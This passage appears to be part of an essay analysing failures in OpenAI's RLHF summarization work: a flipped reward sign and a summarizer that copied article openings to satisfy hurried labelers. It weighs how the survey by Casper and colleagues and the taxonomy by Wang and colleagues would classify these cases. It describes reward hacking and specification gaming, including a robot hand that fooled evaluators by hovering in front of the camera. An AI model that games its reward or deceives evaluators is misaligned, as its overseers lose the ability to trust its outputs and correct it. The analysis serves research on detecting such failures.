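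OpenAI's other measurements did raise suspicion. A count of copied sentences exposed the behavior, and the loss to lead-3 showed that labelers were happy with a rule that involves no judgment. The researchers also regularly labeled outputs themselves. They trusted themselves to do the task honestly, but wrote that they were "epistemically uneasy" about publishing such numbers, and the accuracy check was the only result from their own labels that they reported. Their caution is understandable, since researchers grading their own model have a conflict of interest, but it meant that most of the published comparisons came from the labelers whose judgment was in doubt.

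The reversed model would have done badly in the labelers' comparisons, and anyone who read a page of its output could have seen the problem. Someone could have missed it only by relying on certain automatic measurements, such as a plot of the reward after its sign had flipped.

Casper and colleagues suggest two further ways to detect a policy that is exploiting its reward model: tracking its KL divergence from the starting model, and training several reward models to see where their scores differ. Neither would have helped much here. The KL divergence probably looked normal in the faulty run. Several reward models trained on the same labels would probably all have scored copies high and explicit text low, which would have matched the labelers' choices.

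### How later work classifies the two cases

The sign error became a standard example of specification gaming. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a widely used list, includes it as "Text generator", credited to Gwern. Most of the list's 60 or so entries are about game-playing agents, simulated creatures and robots.

The bug is an odd fit for the list of specification gaming examples. In most of the other entries, a system found an unexpected way to score well, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back. The text model didn't need a loophole, because its reward directly favoured text that people disliked, and even a weak optimizer would have moved towards such text. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post introducing the original list, calls the category "somewhat vague" and aims it at clear hacks rather than merely poor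 solutions.

The list omits the copied summaries, although they arguably fit its definition better. A copied opening can satisfy a labeler's check without being a good summary. The post's emphasis on clear hacks may explain the omission, because copied summaries were usually accurate and some were good.

The closest case on the list is a robot hand that OpenAI and DeepMind researchers trained on human judgments in 2017. The hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. DeepMind uses this case to show that human feedback can introduce errors into a reward model. Casper and colleagues classify it as partial observability, because the evaluators could not see enough to judge. They add that people who have all the information but little time can be in a similar position. That describes the summary labelers, who had the source text but also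 had good reasons not to read it closely.

Casper and colleagues cite the 2019 paper as an example of reward hacking, but for a different result, the nonsense that appeared when OpenAI trained without a KL penalty. The copying clearly fits their category of mistakes that people make because of limited time, attention or care. They note that paying evaluators per example encourages them to cut corners, and that many evaluators can make the same mistake. They call the problem tractable, meaning that better methods could address it without abandoning human feedback, and OpenAI's 2020 labeling gives that view some support. But they also cite a 2022 study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. Hourly pay and better training may therefore not be enough when mistakes are hard to see.

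The sign error does not fit neatly into the survey's scheme, which divides problems among the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. It would have to go under the policy, since the feedback and the reward model were sound, but the problems listed there are ones such as unstable training and goal misgeneralization. The survey's proposed disclosures would still have helped. They include published evaluations of the finished policy, with attempts to provoke bad behavior, and any such evaluation would have caught a model that wrote explicit text after every prompt.

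The copying comes closest to what Wang and colleagues' more recent classification calls feature-level exploitation. In this kind of failure, a model produces more of some surface feature that people tend to reward, such as length, flattery or attractive formatting. Wang and colleagues describe such features as having no causal connection to doing the task well. Copying fits that description less clearly, because a sentence lifted from an article is more likely to be true.
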